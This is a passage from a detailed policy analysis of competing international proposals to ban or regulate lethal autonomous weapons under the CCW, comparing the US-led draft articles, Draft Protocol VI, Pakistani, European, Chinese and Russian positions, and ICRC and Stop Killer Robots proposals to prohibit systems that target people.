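Article 6 lists things that states "should" do, such as training personnel, providing controls that people can understand and investigating incidents. Under Article 7, the draft articles do not create any legal obligation. Existing law forbids attacks on civilians but has no general rule against designing a machine to carry them out, so a government could argue that the draft's ban on unlawful designs ("must not be designed") is only advice.

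### Why the sponsors rely on existing law

The United States explained the reasoning most fully in its 2024 submission. It argued that humanitarian law already forbids attacks on civilians, and that a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon has the same duties as one who sends out a platoon. No rule forbids weapons that select their own targets, and militaries have used them for decades, including the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems and missiles that find their target only after launch. On this view, states do not yet need new rules, because they cannot tell whether there is a gap until they agree how the existing rules apply to these weapons.

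The argument is persuasive for the worst acts, because a new clause against killing civilians with autonomous drones would add little to the old rule against killing civilians. The argument is less persuasive on how much an army must know before it launches a weapon, where the law relies on terms such as "feasible" precautions and "excessive" harm. Reasonable officers have always disagreed about what these terms mean, but each of them decided one attack at a time, whereas a target profile applies one team's answer wherever an army sends the weapon.

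The ICRC took a similar view when the expert group's May 2023 session produced a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limits. Its *Statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2023) accepted that structure as a possible basis for new rules but called for "more specific and practical regulations". The sponsors could fairly reply that their articles are more specific than the general duties. But because of Article 7, an army could ignore every item on the lists without breaking any new rule. Both sides think armies need detailed guidance, but they disagree about whether it should be binding.

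The sponsors also expect autonomy to protect civilians. In its submission, the United States argues that software can combine several sensors to identify a target more accurately, and can choose an aim point and angle that spare the surroundings. An army that risks only a machine can also watch for longer before it fires. The United States fears that new bans would slow the development of such weapons and leave armies with older "dumb" ones. The submission offers no measurements to support these claims, and precise aim does not protect civilians if the software has chosen the wrong truck. This is still a decent argument against banning autonomy as such, but it does not support allowing a weapon whose accuracy nobody has measured.

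Another concern is that a broad ban would catch defensive weapons that few people object to. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships, shoots at incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a sailor could. In September 2025, France and several other delegations pointed out that a weapon can fall within the definition without being prohibited, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter on the talks. That deals with most of the concern, although a navy might still worry that states will move a weapon from the regulated tier to the banned one at a later conference.

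The articles also deliberately omit any general requirement of human control. The United States distinguishes control over a weapon from judgement about the use of force. A soldier who approves every strike by reflex has full control but exercises hardly any judgement. An American system briefly takes control from the pilot when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, but it does what the pilot would want. The soldier example is a good reason not to treat an approval button as a safeguard. The aircraft example applies less well to targeting, because every pilot wants to avoid the ground, while the right target is often in doubt.

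### Proving an unlawful purpose

No government is likely to admit that it designed a weapon to attack civilians. Norinco could advertise a laser that would injure an enemy's eyes because no treaty had yet banned such weapons, but attacking civilians has been a war crime for generations, so nobody will state that purpose in a leaflet or a contract. A sponsor could reply that the ban does not depend on an admission. It would give an engineer or a company lawyer grounds to refuse an order, and it would force officials who wanted such a weapon to invent a cover story, which other documents might contradict. These effects would be useful, but the countries where engineers and lawyers can refuse most safely are unlikely to order such a weapon.

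The draft articles also do not settle what state of mind an investigator would have to prove. States disagree about the mental element in the existing rule against making civilians the object of attack, according to the announcement of an Oxford panel at the May 2023 session, published by UNODA. Suppose a company knows that its software mistakes farmers with long tools for riflemen, and sells the weapon anyway for use in farming country. The company may have broken the draft ban if knowledge is enough, but not if "designed to target civilians" requires that it wanted to kill farmers.

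The best reply to the problem of proof is that investigators in many fields infer purpose from what people did. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether a state may hold a toxic chemical depends partly on the purpose, and inspectors can compare the kinds and amounts in a factory with the purpose the state declares. An autonomous weapon can leave more evidence than a drum of chemicals, because somebody has to describe its targets in advance. The American submission similarly notes, though in support of a different point, that designers can consider the legal implications of a weapon's programming before anyone uses it, and that the weapon can keep automatic logs of what it does.

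Investigators would probably start with the specification that the army gave the company. If it limited how many targets the weapon could miss but not how many civilians it could hit, the company would need to explain why. The training data, the labelled images from which the software learned to recognise things, could reveal more. Engineers who want a weapon to hold fire near civilians need many pictures of civilians with a label that means "do not attack". If pictures of civilians carry the same label as pictures of tanks, an innocent reason is hard to think of. Test records would show what the engineers counted as a success. This evidence could also settle whether the software in the airfield gun discussed earlier recognises people in order to shoot them or to spare them.

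Training data will not always reveal a weapon's purpose, because a company may buy recognition software that somebody else trained on ordinary photographs. A more serious problem is that the suspected party holds the evidence. The articles rely on legal reviews and investigations by the state that owns the weapon and do not provide for declarations or foreign inspectors. An outsider would usually need a captured weapon, a whistleblower or a court with power over the company's files to obtain the evidence.

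A ban that depends on proving a weapon's purpose would not cover one that was designed for lawful use but that its users cannot control. The ICRC (2026) warned that armies were loosening the limits on where, and against what, they use autonomous weapons, while adding swarms and artificial intelligence. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for a ban on systems that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Türk also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people "by design or in practice".

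The sponsors can fairly reply that Article 1(2) already rules out developing weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or control, so the objection is weaker against this draft than against a ban based on purpose alone. But the article requires only as much control as is needed in the circumstances, and the army that wants the weapon decides how much that is.

### Three weapons under the articles

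Suppose an occupying army wants to drive the inhabitants out of a town and orders small drones that attack anyone on foot. Article 1(1)(a) forbids exactly this purpose, but even such a clear violation could be hard to prove. The army could describe the drones in the contract as protection against infiltrators and claim that it will release them only over trenches where everyone is a combatant. Article 3 allows an army to close off a military position in this way, and drones for that use would not need to distinguish civilians from soldiers. An investigator would therefore need evidence beyond the drones themselves, such as a test in a mock market or an order to deliver them to the town. If the army does release them in the town, it breaks the existing law on distinction, whatever they were designed for.

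The second weapon is a munition that circles over a battlefield and dives at tanks. In trials it attacks 90% of the tanks it sees, but also 20% of the civilian trucks. None of the three design prohibitions applies, because its makers want it to hit tanks, it does not invariably do excessive harm, and a commander orders each launch. It also satisfies Article 1(2), because the army can anticipate the weapon's effects from its known error rate and control them by choosing where to send it.

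Legality then depends on how the munitions are used. If an army sends enough of them over a front with ten tanks and two civilian trucks, it should expect to hit nine tanks and probably no truck. Over a highway with two tanks and a hundred trucks, the same munitions would hit about two tanks and twenty trucks. Articles 3 to 5 would clearly prohibit the highway attack. They would leave many cases in between to the commander, because the sponsors did not set a numerical threshold for "adequate reliability" or require an army to publish its test results. If the company had never tested the munition on trucks, nobody could anticipate what it would do to them, and the weapon would fail Article 1(2). The articles thus restrict an untested weapon more than an inaccurate one, which seems right.

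The airfield gun is the third case. Five years after the army reviewed it and found it lawful, a technician loads the profile that matches people, and a commander turns the gun on a road that refugees are using. The commander has broken the rules on distinction, as under existing law, but the articles would not clearly have stopped the technician. Whether anyone has broken the design prohibition depends on whether loading a file counts as designing a weapon, which the articles leave open. They list legal reviews among the measures "during development" and do not require another after a change. The sponsors mention features that limit which targets a weapon can engage, which would include a lock on the profile, but states need only consider them.

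### The sponsors in 2026

The sponsors kept returning to the draft articles, and their number grew to eleven. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined by 2024 (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*), and Czechia joined in 2025. But UNODA's list of working papers for 2026 does not include the draft articles. In November 2025, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper on behalf of 44 states, none of them sponsors of the draft articles, that treated the chair's rolling text as a sufficient basis for completing the group's mandate.

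In March 2026 United States delegates still held to their country's main position, that existing law was enough, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the West Point military academy. They rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", which resembles the language of Article 2. In November JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the failure to agree on treaty negotiations to American and Russian opposition.

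The positions of other sponsors are less clear. Politico's sources named Britain, Japan and South Korea among the states resisting binding rules in November. Stop Killer Robots (2024) reported that Australia opposed negotiating a binding instrument that year, but its position may have changed. Canada has worked on narrower questions with governments that want a treaty, producing a 2024 paper on bias in autonomous weapons with Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico and Panama. None of the eleven sponsors blocked the September 2026 report, and they could accept it without giving up the argument about existing law. Türkiye, which never sponsored the articles, stated for the record that month that the report's references to control and human judgement did not create new legal standards, according to a UN transcript.

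## Draft Protocol VI and other proposals to ban systems outside human control

The United States and its co-sponsors wanted to ban autonomous weapons designed for an unlawful purpose. Other governments have proposed banning autonomous weapons that people do not control, even if their makers intend them to hit only military targets such as tanks. Under these proposals, an investigator would not have to prove what a company intended, but governments would have to agree on who must control what, and at what point in an attack.

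States proposed four versions of a ban on autonomous weapons outside human control in 2022 and 2023. Draft Protocol VI would become the sixth protocol to the CCW. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) lists fourteen sponsors for its revised version, nine of them Latin American and the others Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Palestine, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. Pakistan submitted its own proposal in 2023. In July 2022, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed a two-tier approach, and China suggested dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. Anand and Puscas describe the European and Chinese papers in their survey.

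| Proposal | Key phrase | Who must control what, and when | What states may not do with a banned weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Protocol VI | "outside meaningful human control" | Operators must be able to supervise and abort while the weapon operates | Develop, produce, possess, acquire, deploy, transfer or use it |
| Pakistan | "human control over the decision to use force" | A person must control the decision, either at launch or at each strike | Develop, deploy or use it |
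| Seven European states | "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" | Someone in the chain of command must have some control at some stage | Develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use it |
| China | "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process" | A person must be able to intervene at some point in the task | Not specified |

### Draft Protocol VI

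The first version, Argentina and others' *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), defines meaningful human control partly by what it should achieve. People must apply enough judgement to preserve "human agency, responsibility, proportionality and accountability" in decisions about using a weapon. Operators must also be able to supervise the weapon effectively, intervene in its operation and abort it. These abilities are the more useful part of the definition because an inspector can check whether a weapon has an abort command but cannot measure agency.

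The ban itself was weak. It covered weapons whose autonomous functions were "designed to be used to conduct attacks outside meaningful human control", but only if their use also broke humanitarian law or "the dictates of public conscience". A weapon that nobody could supervise or stop, but that reliably hit only tanks, would therefore have escaped the ban unless a government argued that uncontrolled killing in itself offends the public conscience. An army still could not have fielded such a weapon lawfully, because the next section of the same article required states to keep meaningful human control over any weapon with autonomy throughout its life cycle.

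The sponsors revised the text in May 2023. In a 2024 United Nations collection of national views, they said they had improved the wording on weapons outside human control. They wrote that the new ban covers weapons that "cannot be used with meaningful human control", including weapons that nobody can predict or explain, and extends to designing them. They also repeated the phrase about weapons "designed to be used" outside such control.

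The two phrases differ for a gun that has both a manual and an automatic mode. Soldiers can use it with full control in manual mode, so a ban on weapons that "cannot" be used with control would not cover it. But its automatic mode may be designed for attacks that nobody supervises. In this case the design wording covers more than the capability wording, the reverse of what happened with mines. The design is also easier to prove than an intention to kill civilians, because examining the weapon can show that it lacks a video link or an abort command.

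The revised draft has a separate article on regulation, which incorporates parts of the American-led draft articles. The article requires that people be able to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. The 2022 version also provided for national rules on registering and tracking autonomous weapons, and for annual compliance reports.

### Pakistan and the decision to use force

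Pakistan's *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) would ban any autonomous weapon without "human control over the decision to use force". A weapon would also be illegal if it could not distinguish civilians from combatants, caused unnecessary suffering, or had effects that people could not adequately predict, understand and explain. Some of the proposal's other grounds for a ban are too broad. One would ban weapons that cause more civilian harm than the military advantage justifies, but even an ordinary bomb can do that, depending on where it is dropped.

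The control phrase is hard to interpret because it is unclear when the decision to use force takes place. A commander who launches a drone against enemy tanks has decided to use force, but so, in a sense, has the software that picks a particular tank twenty minutes later. Pakistan's paper calls it "extremely problematic" to delegate target selection and engagement, and says that any weapon with these functions outside human control breaks humanitarian law. That suggests a person must decide on each strike. If so, the proposal would ban practically every autonomous weapon.

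Other passages suggest that a weapon could select its own targets. Permitted weapons must be reliable and predictable "in the identification and selection of potential targets", and must not change their own targeting parameters without a person's approval. These rules would matter less if a person picked every target. Perhaps the drafters had in mind weapons that propose targets for a person to approve, but they do not say so.

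Permitted weapons must meet strict conditions. They may target only objects that are military "by nature", which includes tanks but not civilian trucks carrying ammunition. They must have limits on area and time, a person must be able to interrupt them at every stage, and they may operate only where there are no civilians.

### The European two-tier paper

The seven European states set a much lower threshold. According to Anand and Puscas, they would ban lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". Because of the word "completely", the ban would not cover most real weapons, which a soldier launches on someone's orders, for a purpose that an officer has approved. It might cover the patrol boat mentioned earlier, which starts a second mission on its own. France and Germany had made a similar proposal in 2021, and accepted that software could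 do some of the calculations for identifying a target, up to the point of engagement.

The European states put most of their requirements in the second tier, for weapons that remain lawful. During development, people must test whether the weapon is reliable and predictable. Before a mission, they must define the objective and the types of target, and set limits on time and area. During use, they must exercise judgement about distinction, proportionality and precaution, approve any substantial change to the mission, and be able to deactivate the weapon "unless technically not feasible". The states also call for reviews after an attack, investigations and the prosecution of grave breaches.

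The limits on time and area would affect an army far more than the ban would. Using both is reasonable, since a commander can adapt the limits to each mission, while a ban has to cover every mission. But a reader who hears that France and Germany want to outlaw weapons outside human control may imagine a much larger class of weapons than the two countries described.

Bulgaria later joined France, Germany, Norway and three other states in a more detailed paper. When Bulgaria explained its view in the same 2024 UN collection, it kept the phrase "completely outside human control". It also wanted people to approve rules on time and area before every mission, and the use of force to stay within the commander's initial intent. On this view, a commander can exercise control by planning well, without watching the strike.

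### China's five characteristics

China's paper identifies an unacceptable weapon by five characteristics, which Anand and Puscas summarize.

Lethality means that the weapon carries a sufficient lethal payload. Armed drones generally meet this condition.

Autonomy means that nobody intervenes or exercises control at any point in the process of carrying out a task. The paper divides that process into stages such as observation, orientation, decision and action, and accepts that autonomy in some of them may not cause indiscriminate harm. A weapon probably falls outside this category if a crew member watches the camera feed and can call off the strike.

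Impossibility of termination means that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A manufacturer can avoid this by adding an abort command.

Indiscriminate killing means that the device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". Even a weapon with a crude target profile attacks some things and not others, so almost no weapon that an army would buy fits this description. Humanitarian law already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature.

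Evolution means that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect. A weapon does not evolve in this sense if its software cannot change after launch.

The paper proposes a ban only on weapons with all five characteristics: they are lethal, operate without human supervision, cannot be stopped, attack whatever they encounter and learn new abilities in the field. No sensible army would want such a weapon, because it would be about as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy. The ban would not cover the Harpy-like radar hunter without a radio link, which has the first three characteristics but attacks only radars and does not learn.

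Treating each characteristic as sufficient would not work either, because lethality alone would then make every rifle unacceptable. A more useful rule would ban lethal weapons that have any one of the other four characteristics. China's paper says that unacceptable weapons "include but are not limited to" these characteristics. A lawyer could read that phrase as allowing bans on other kinds of weapon, or as allowing a sixth condition that would narrow the ban further.

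China's two categories, acceptable and unacceptable weapons, also leave a gap. An acceptable weapon must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. Nobody can suspend the radar hunter after launch, so it fits neither category. The paper does not explain what an army should do with it.

Breaking Defense (2023) called China's definition "uniquely restrictive". The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) argues that the definition excludes many weapons China is developing, which gives China a motive for keeping it. China did, however, propose a legal ban, while the United States proposed articles that would create no obligations. China told the UN in 2024 that the ban should follow the example of the protocol on blinding lasers. That protocol does not forbid development, so a state could presumably build and store even a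 weapon with all five characteristics.

According to the Lieber Institute, China kept these criteria through the 2025 sessions. In October 2025 it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", by which it means after states agree on definitions and scope. It then abstained when 156 states voted in a General Assembly committee for urgent work on an instrument. In September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, its delegate welcomed the expert group's report and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate", but did not mention the five characteristics.

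### One drone under the four proposals

A drone could search an area for an hour, choose a vehicle that matches a target profile, and attack it. The crew could recall the drone at any time but would not approve the target.

Draft Protocol VI would probably allow the drone, because the crew can abort its operation. But the crew must also be able to supervise it effectively, which they can do if the drone sends them a picture of the chosen vehicle and leaves them enough time to react. If they never see what it is about to hit, they have little control over the attack, even though they control the mission, and the revised ban might apply. The 2022 version would still allow the drone as long as its use complied with humanitarian law and did not offend the public conscience.

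Pakistan's proposal would probably ban the drone, because software decides which vehicle to destroy. If the launch counts as the decision to use force, the ban would not apply, but the drone would have to meet the conditions for permitted weapons. Its recall command satisfies one of them. Its target profile would also have to match tanks and not trucks, and the crew could send it only where there were no civilians, which excludes most roads.

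The European paper would allow the drone with conditions. A commander orders the launch, so the drone is not completely outside human control. The hour, the area's boundaries and the target profile are the kinds of limits the second tier requires, but the army would also need good evidence that the drone behaves predictably.

The drone does not meet the definition of an "unacceptable" weapon in China's paper. It is lethal and perhaps autonomous in China's sense, but the crew can stop it, it attacks selectively and it does not learn. It would count as "acceptable" if it were reliable and complied with humanitarian law.

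An army might remove the drone's recall command if the enemy jams radio signals. The revised draft Protocol VI would then probably ban the drone, because nobody could abort its operation. Pakistan's proposal would ban it even on the lenient reading, since a person must be able to interrupt a permitted weapon at every stage. The European paper might still allow the drone, because it makes an exception for cases where deactivation is technically not feasible. In China's scheme, the drone would fall between the two categories, as the radar hunter does.

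### Agreement on the chair's wording

By 2025, most of these governments had shifted their support to the chair's rolling text. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) represented 39 parties, including Pakistan, eleven of the fourteen sponsors of the revised draft Protocol VI, and all the states behind the European paper except the Netherlands, whose ambassador was chairing the talks. According to the Lieber Institute, the statement called for immediate negotiations based on the rolling text.

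The rolling text referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control". The December 2025 version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), said that such control was needed to make the use and effects of the weapons lawful. It listed measures for achieving this control, including a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations. Pakistan and France could both support the phrase, though their earlier proposals would treat the drone differently.

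Even Canada, a sponsor of the American-led draft, accepted in 2024 that weapons able to operate without a degree of human control would break humanitarian law. It preferred the term "human involvement" and wanted states to agree on how much the law requires. The principle therefore has support well beyond the four proposals, and states now disagree mostly about how much control is enough.

In September 2026, the expert group agreed on "control and human judgement" and some measures to support them, but did not settle that dispute. Norway's delegate said afterwards that states still had to determine the limits of acceptable autonomy. Norway also regretted the loss of a rule, similar to one the European paper had proposed in 2022, requiring a person to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets. France wanted experts to continue working on that point. Panama, a sponsor of draft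 Protocol VI, regretted the lack of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control, and still wanted a protocol with specific prohibitions.

### Whether "meaningful" is too vague

A common objection is that nobody can tell in advance how much control is meaningful. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) warned the expert group that armies might build weapons with "performative" or "nominal" human control, in which a human overseer would make the weapons look lawful without being an effective safeguard. It wanted the overseer to understand the context and be mentally and physically able to question the system's suggestions. For example, an operator might watch twelve of the drones described above, each of which strikes ten seconds after selecting a vehicle. If several select vehicles at once, the operator has a recall button for every drone but not enough time to use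 the buttons sensibly.

The United States has objected for a different reason. According to the Lieber Institute, it holds that no fixed threshold suits every weapon and mission. A system that shoots down drones under heavy attack may need less human input in the moment than a munition circling over a city. A United Nations transcript records another delegation opposing a requirement that people remain able to give effect to their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. The delegation thought this implied constant control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in practice. This objection overstates the problem for weapons with a recall command but describes it fairly for weapons that lose their radio link.

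One reply is that humanitarian law already uses imprecise standards. Commanders must take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" civilian harm, and nobody proposes dropping these duties because the words are vague. The American-led group itself defined feasible precautions in 2022 as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances. States could define "meaningful" similarly, and the sponsors of draft Protocol VI have already tried.

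This is a good reply for rules on use. A commander who has to judge whether harm will be excessive knows the target, the place and the time, and a court can later consider the same facts. The reply works less well for a ban on development. An engineer must know whether a weapon is legal years before anyone chooses a battlefield, which is impossible if the necessary degree of control depends on the context. Draft Protocol VI would oblige states to prevent and suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction, so this uncertainty could have serious personal consequences for the engineer.

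Drafters could reduce the problem by banning the development of weapons that lack specific features, such as an abort command or fixed limits on time and area, and applying the broader standard only to use. Article 36, the British campaign group, took a similar view of the rolling text in 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it called "meaningful human control" an "overarching shorthand" that needs more specific obligations to give it substance. A ban based on specific features would be narrower than many campaigners want, and armies would argue for exceptions where the enemy jams signals, but a manufacturer could tell whether it was complying.

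### Russia and national choice

Russia accepts that people must control autonomous weapons but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of control, a position its delegate repeated in September 2026. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) reports that Russia regards a single international standard such as "meaningful human control" as inappropriate and unrelated to existing law. The paper also lists measures Russia considers suitable, including limits on targets, area, time and scale, realistic testing, operator training, and the technical means to intervene or switch a weapon off.

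This list is similar to the European second tier. The main difference is that under Russia's approach no other state could object if an army left out a measure. China also wanted states to choose their own measures for acceptable weapons. This has some merit because armies face different threats and a rule that suits a ship may not suit an infantry unit, but states could agree on a minimum and still leave the details to each army. Pakistan's 2023 paper argued more convincingly that other states cannot verify national measures, and that national authorities alone should not decide questions of compliance.

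Russia's definition would narrow the subject further. According to Anand and Puscas, Russia's 2022 paper defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that carries out missions without any involvement of an operator, and it excludes unmanned aerial vehicles and existing highly automated military systems. A rule that used this definition would therefore not cover the drone that searches for vehicles, even if its crew could not recall it.

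Russia's conduct in Ukraine also shows that human control does little to protect civilians if the operator wants to break the law. Some Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the operator in control even when the enemy jams radio signals. The Lieber Institute article says that Russian forces have used such drones to hunt civilians. It reports that short-range drones, with or without cables, killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025. None of the four proposals would ban a drone that its operator steers into a civilian, because a person controls it throughout.

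## The Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots proposals: banning systems that target people

The drone that searches for vehicles could instead search for people on foot. Draft Protocol VI would probably still allow it if its crew could watch the video and call off each strike in time. The ICRC and the campaign groups would ban it because they object to what it attacks as well as to how little control its users have. Their proposals would let armies use autonomous weapons only against objects, never against people, including enemy soldiers.

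### A legal body and a coalition of campaigners

Unlike the campaign groups, the ICRC has tasks that governments gave it under the Geneva Conventions, such as visiting prisoners of war. Its mission includes strengthening humanitarian law. It needs the trust of armies and argues mainly from law they already accept. Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of 270 civil society organisations, according to Human Rights Watch, which co-founded it. Article 36 also has close ties to the coalition. The podcast *Machines not targeting people* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021) presented Article 36's case, and by 2026 Elizabeth Minor was the coalition's head of policy. Because the campaigns are linked, their agreement with one another counts for less than their agreement with the ICRC.

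In *Our policies*, Stop Killer Robots calls for a treaty that would prohibit both systems that target people and systems that do not allow meaningful human control, and would regulate all others. Human Rights Watch proposed much the same in 2020. Moyes (2019) presented Article 36's wording on systems that target people in *Autonomy in weapons systems*. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* called for a rule on what users must understand.

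| Organisation | Systems that target people | Systems beyond understanding or control |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Ban those "designed or used to target humans directly" | Ban those whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain |
| Stop Killer Robots | Ban all that "use sensors to target humans" | Ban those that do not allow meaningful human control |
| Human Rights Watch | Ban those that select people by data such as weight, heat or sound | Ban those that by their nature lack meaningful human control, including some that use machine learning |
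| Moyes and Article 36 | Ban all that "use sensors to identify people as targets" | Require users to understand the system and its likely effects where they use it |

The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons is aimed at software that keeps learning after launch and at some swarms, whose combined behaviour a commander can estimate only as a range of probabilities. Stop Killer Robots' proposed ban on uncontrolled weapons is wider. For example, a gun might reliably fire only at tanks but have no timer and no way to switch it off. Because its effects are easy to explain, the ICRC would limit how long it could operate and require that it can disable itself. Stop Killer Robots would ban it outright because nobody can limit how long it operates.

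The coalition's wording on targeting people is stricter than any proposal based on control, because it would ban systems that target humans even when an army uses them with meaningful human control. Whether the ban covers a weapon depends on whether the operator must approve a strike or can only veto it. If software picks out a soldier and fires unless the operator objects within ten seconds, the weapon is autonomous and the ban applies. If the software waits for the operator to press a key, the weapon falls outside the definition. An army could comply by adding the key, even if its operators then approved every strike by reflex. But a weapon that needs the key cannot keep killing people after the enemy has jammed its radio link, and preventing that may be the ban's most useful practical effect.

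### The ICRC's clause of August 2026

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) put the demand into treaty language. Its clause would prohibit states, in all circumstances, from developing or using autonomous weapons "designed or used in such a manner" that a person sets them off by being present, coming close or touching them. It would also prohibit autonomous weapons whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons".

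The words about presence, proximity and contact come from the Mine Ban Treaty, which covers only mines "designed" to explode in that way. The ICRC added "or used", so once an army has used a weapon against people, nobody has to prove what the manufacturer intended. The reference to target profiles helps before anyone has used the weapon, because an inspector who finds a profile of a walking person in its software does not need to establish why it is there.

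The clause works fairly well for the airfield gun. The gun is lawful as long as its profile matches only small drones, whereas a capability test would have banned it because a technician could load a different file. If the company supplies a second profile that matches people, it has developed a banned weapon, however it markets the gun. If the technician writes that profile without the company's knowledge, the army breaks the rule when it uses the gun, and the company has probably done nothing wrong.

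The word "designed" still matters when a target profile is too crude to represent anything in particular. A company might program a gun to fire at any warm object that moves at walking speed, and say that it had slow ground robots in mind. The profile does not obviously "represent" people, but people will trigger the gun. The ICRC could argue that the company designed it "in such a manner" that they would, since that phrase describes how the gun works rather than what the company intended. A government that takes "designed" to refer to purpose could disagree, as France and Britain did over tripwires. In that dispute, the ICRC spoke of mines that people would "easily" or were "likely" to set off. The new clause has no such word, so a government could object that it bans every anti-tank munition that might mistake a person for a tank once in a million flights. Restoring "likely" would answer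 this objection, and inspectors could use dummies to test whether people were likely to trigger a weapon.

Stop Killer Robots has sometimes relied on intention in its wording. *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), a guide for policymakers, refers to systems "designed to target humans". *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021) defines them as systems with target profiles "intended to represent people". The company with the warm-object gun could deny that intention, so the ICRC's wording is better on this point.

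Another difficulty concerns software that recognises people in order to spare them. *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy* (Moyes, 2019) defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. If a gun fires only when it detects a drone and no person, its target profile includes a condition about people, so a ban on profiles that represent people could cover it. Nobody wants to ban that gun, and drafters could avoid the problem by referring to profiles that represent people "as targets".

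The clause covers only developing and using weapons, so a state that bought anti-personnel drones from a country outside the treaty could stockpile or resell them. Human Rights Watch's 2020 proposal added production, and the Mine Ban Treaty also forbids stockpiling and transfer.

### Surrendering and wounded soldiers

The ICRC's main legal argument is about people whose status changes. The law protects soldiers from the moment they surrender or can no longer defend themselves, which can happen within seconds. The ICRC points out that a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one who is about to fire. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help. Even governments disagree about some signals. Belgium and France regard a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to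 talk.

Deciding whether a civilian may be attacked is no easier. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Soldiers may lawfully attack the thief during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is only to sell the weapons. The user of an autonomous weapon has to make such judgements at launch, about people who have not yet appeared. The ICRC therefore finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using these weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

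It also warns that a swarm unable to recognise surrender could leave no survivors, and that using one might break the existing rule against denying quarter. The ICRC's point is weaker because artillery cannot recognise surrender either, and shelling a trench is not illegal for that reason. But it still has some force, because a gunner chooses a place to shell, while a drone comes close enough to single out one person, at a distance where the law would expect a human attacker to notice raised hands.

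The usual reply is that machines might do better than people. An exhausted, frightened soldier may shoot too early, while an expendable drone can wait. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software meant to stop a weapon from attacking unlawfully. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) dismissed this as an imaginary fix and argued that applying the law is not a kind of computation. This dismissal is too quick, because armies could measure how often software and soldiers attack the wrong people. If the software did clearly better, a ban would lead to more deaths. The ICRC and the United States make opposite predictions, but neither has published such measurements.

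However, a remotely piloted drone is often a better comparison than a frightened soldier. An army that can send an autonomous drone can usually send a remotely piloted one, whose operator is also out of danger and can also wait. Autonomy adds speed, numbers and resistance to jamming, none of which makes it easier to surrender. The absence of fear and anger may not protect people much either. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that killing with these weapons is always systematic, and that this encourages armies to devalue the people they target and weakens the moral agency of those who take part.

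Even very accurate software could target many civilians where they outnumber fighters, as in the example of the tank-hunting munition over a busy highway. Suppose an army sends a weapon over a town with 50 fighters and 5,000 civilians, and its software classifies 99% of people correctly. It would identify about 50 fighters and 50 civilians as targets.

An army could instead clear an area of civilians and let the weapon attack everyone who remains. Stop Killer Robots objects in its advisory note that such areas are unreliable in practice and shift the burden of avoiding harm onto civilians. Article 36 fears that people in a danger zone would have to show that they are not targets, although the law puts the burden on the attacker. These objections are good ones for a town that an army has ordered everyone to leave, because some people always stay, but they are weaker for a stretch of trenches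 where only soldiers have lived for a year. The argument for a ban that covers those trenches has to be about protecting soldiers who are surrendering or wounded, and about human dignity.

### Dignity and bias

The campaigns say that a weapon that kills people because they match a data pattern treats them as objects. *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (Automated Decision Research, 2023), a briefing in the Stop Killer Robots campaign, calls this "digital dehumanisation". The objection covers soldiers as much as civilians, and it applies even when the weapon makes no mistakes. Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, also separated dignity from performance. His paper *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017) treats the question "can they do it?" as only the first concern. The ICRC shares the ethical objection, but its legal paper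 does not discuss it in detail, which is sensible for a body that has to persuade military lawyers.

One may doubt that a soldier killed by an autonomous drone suffers a greater indignity than one killed by a barrage aimed at a map reference, since the gunner did not consider that soldier as an individual either. Article 36's best answer is that someone planning an attack can decide against it even when the target is lawful, perhaps because the enemy is retreating or looks like a child. A commander who has launched the drone has given up that choice for everyone it may attack. This is a real loss, but a gunner also gives up much of that choice, so it does not fully explain why one weapon should be legal and the other not.

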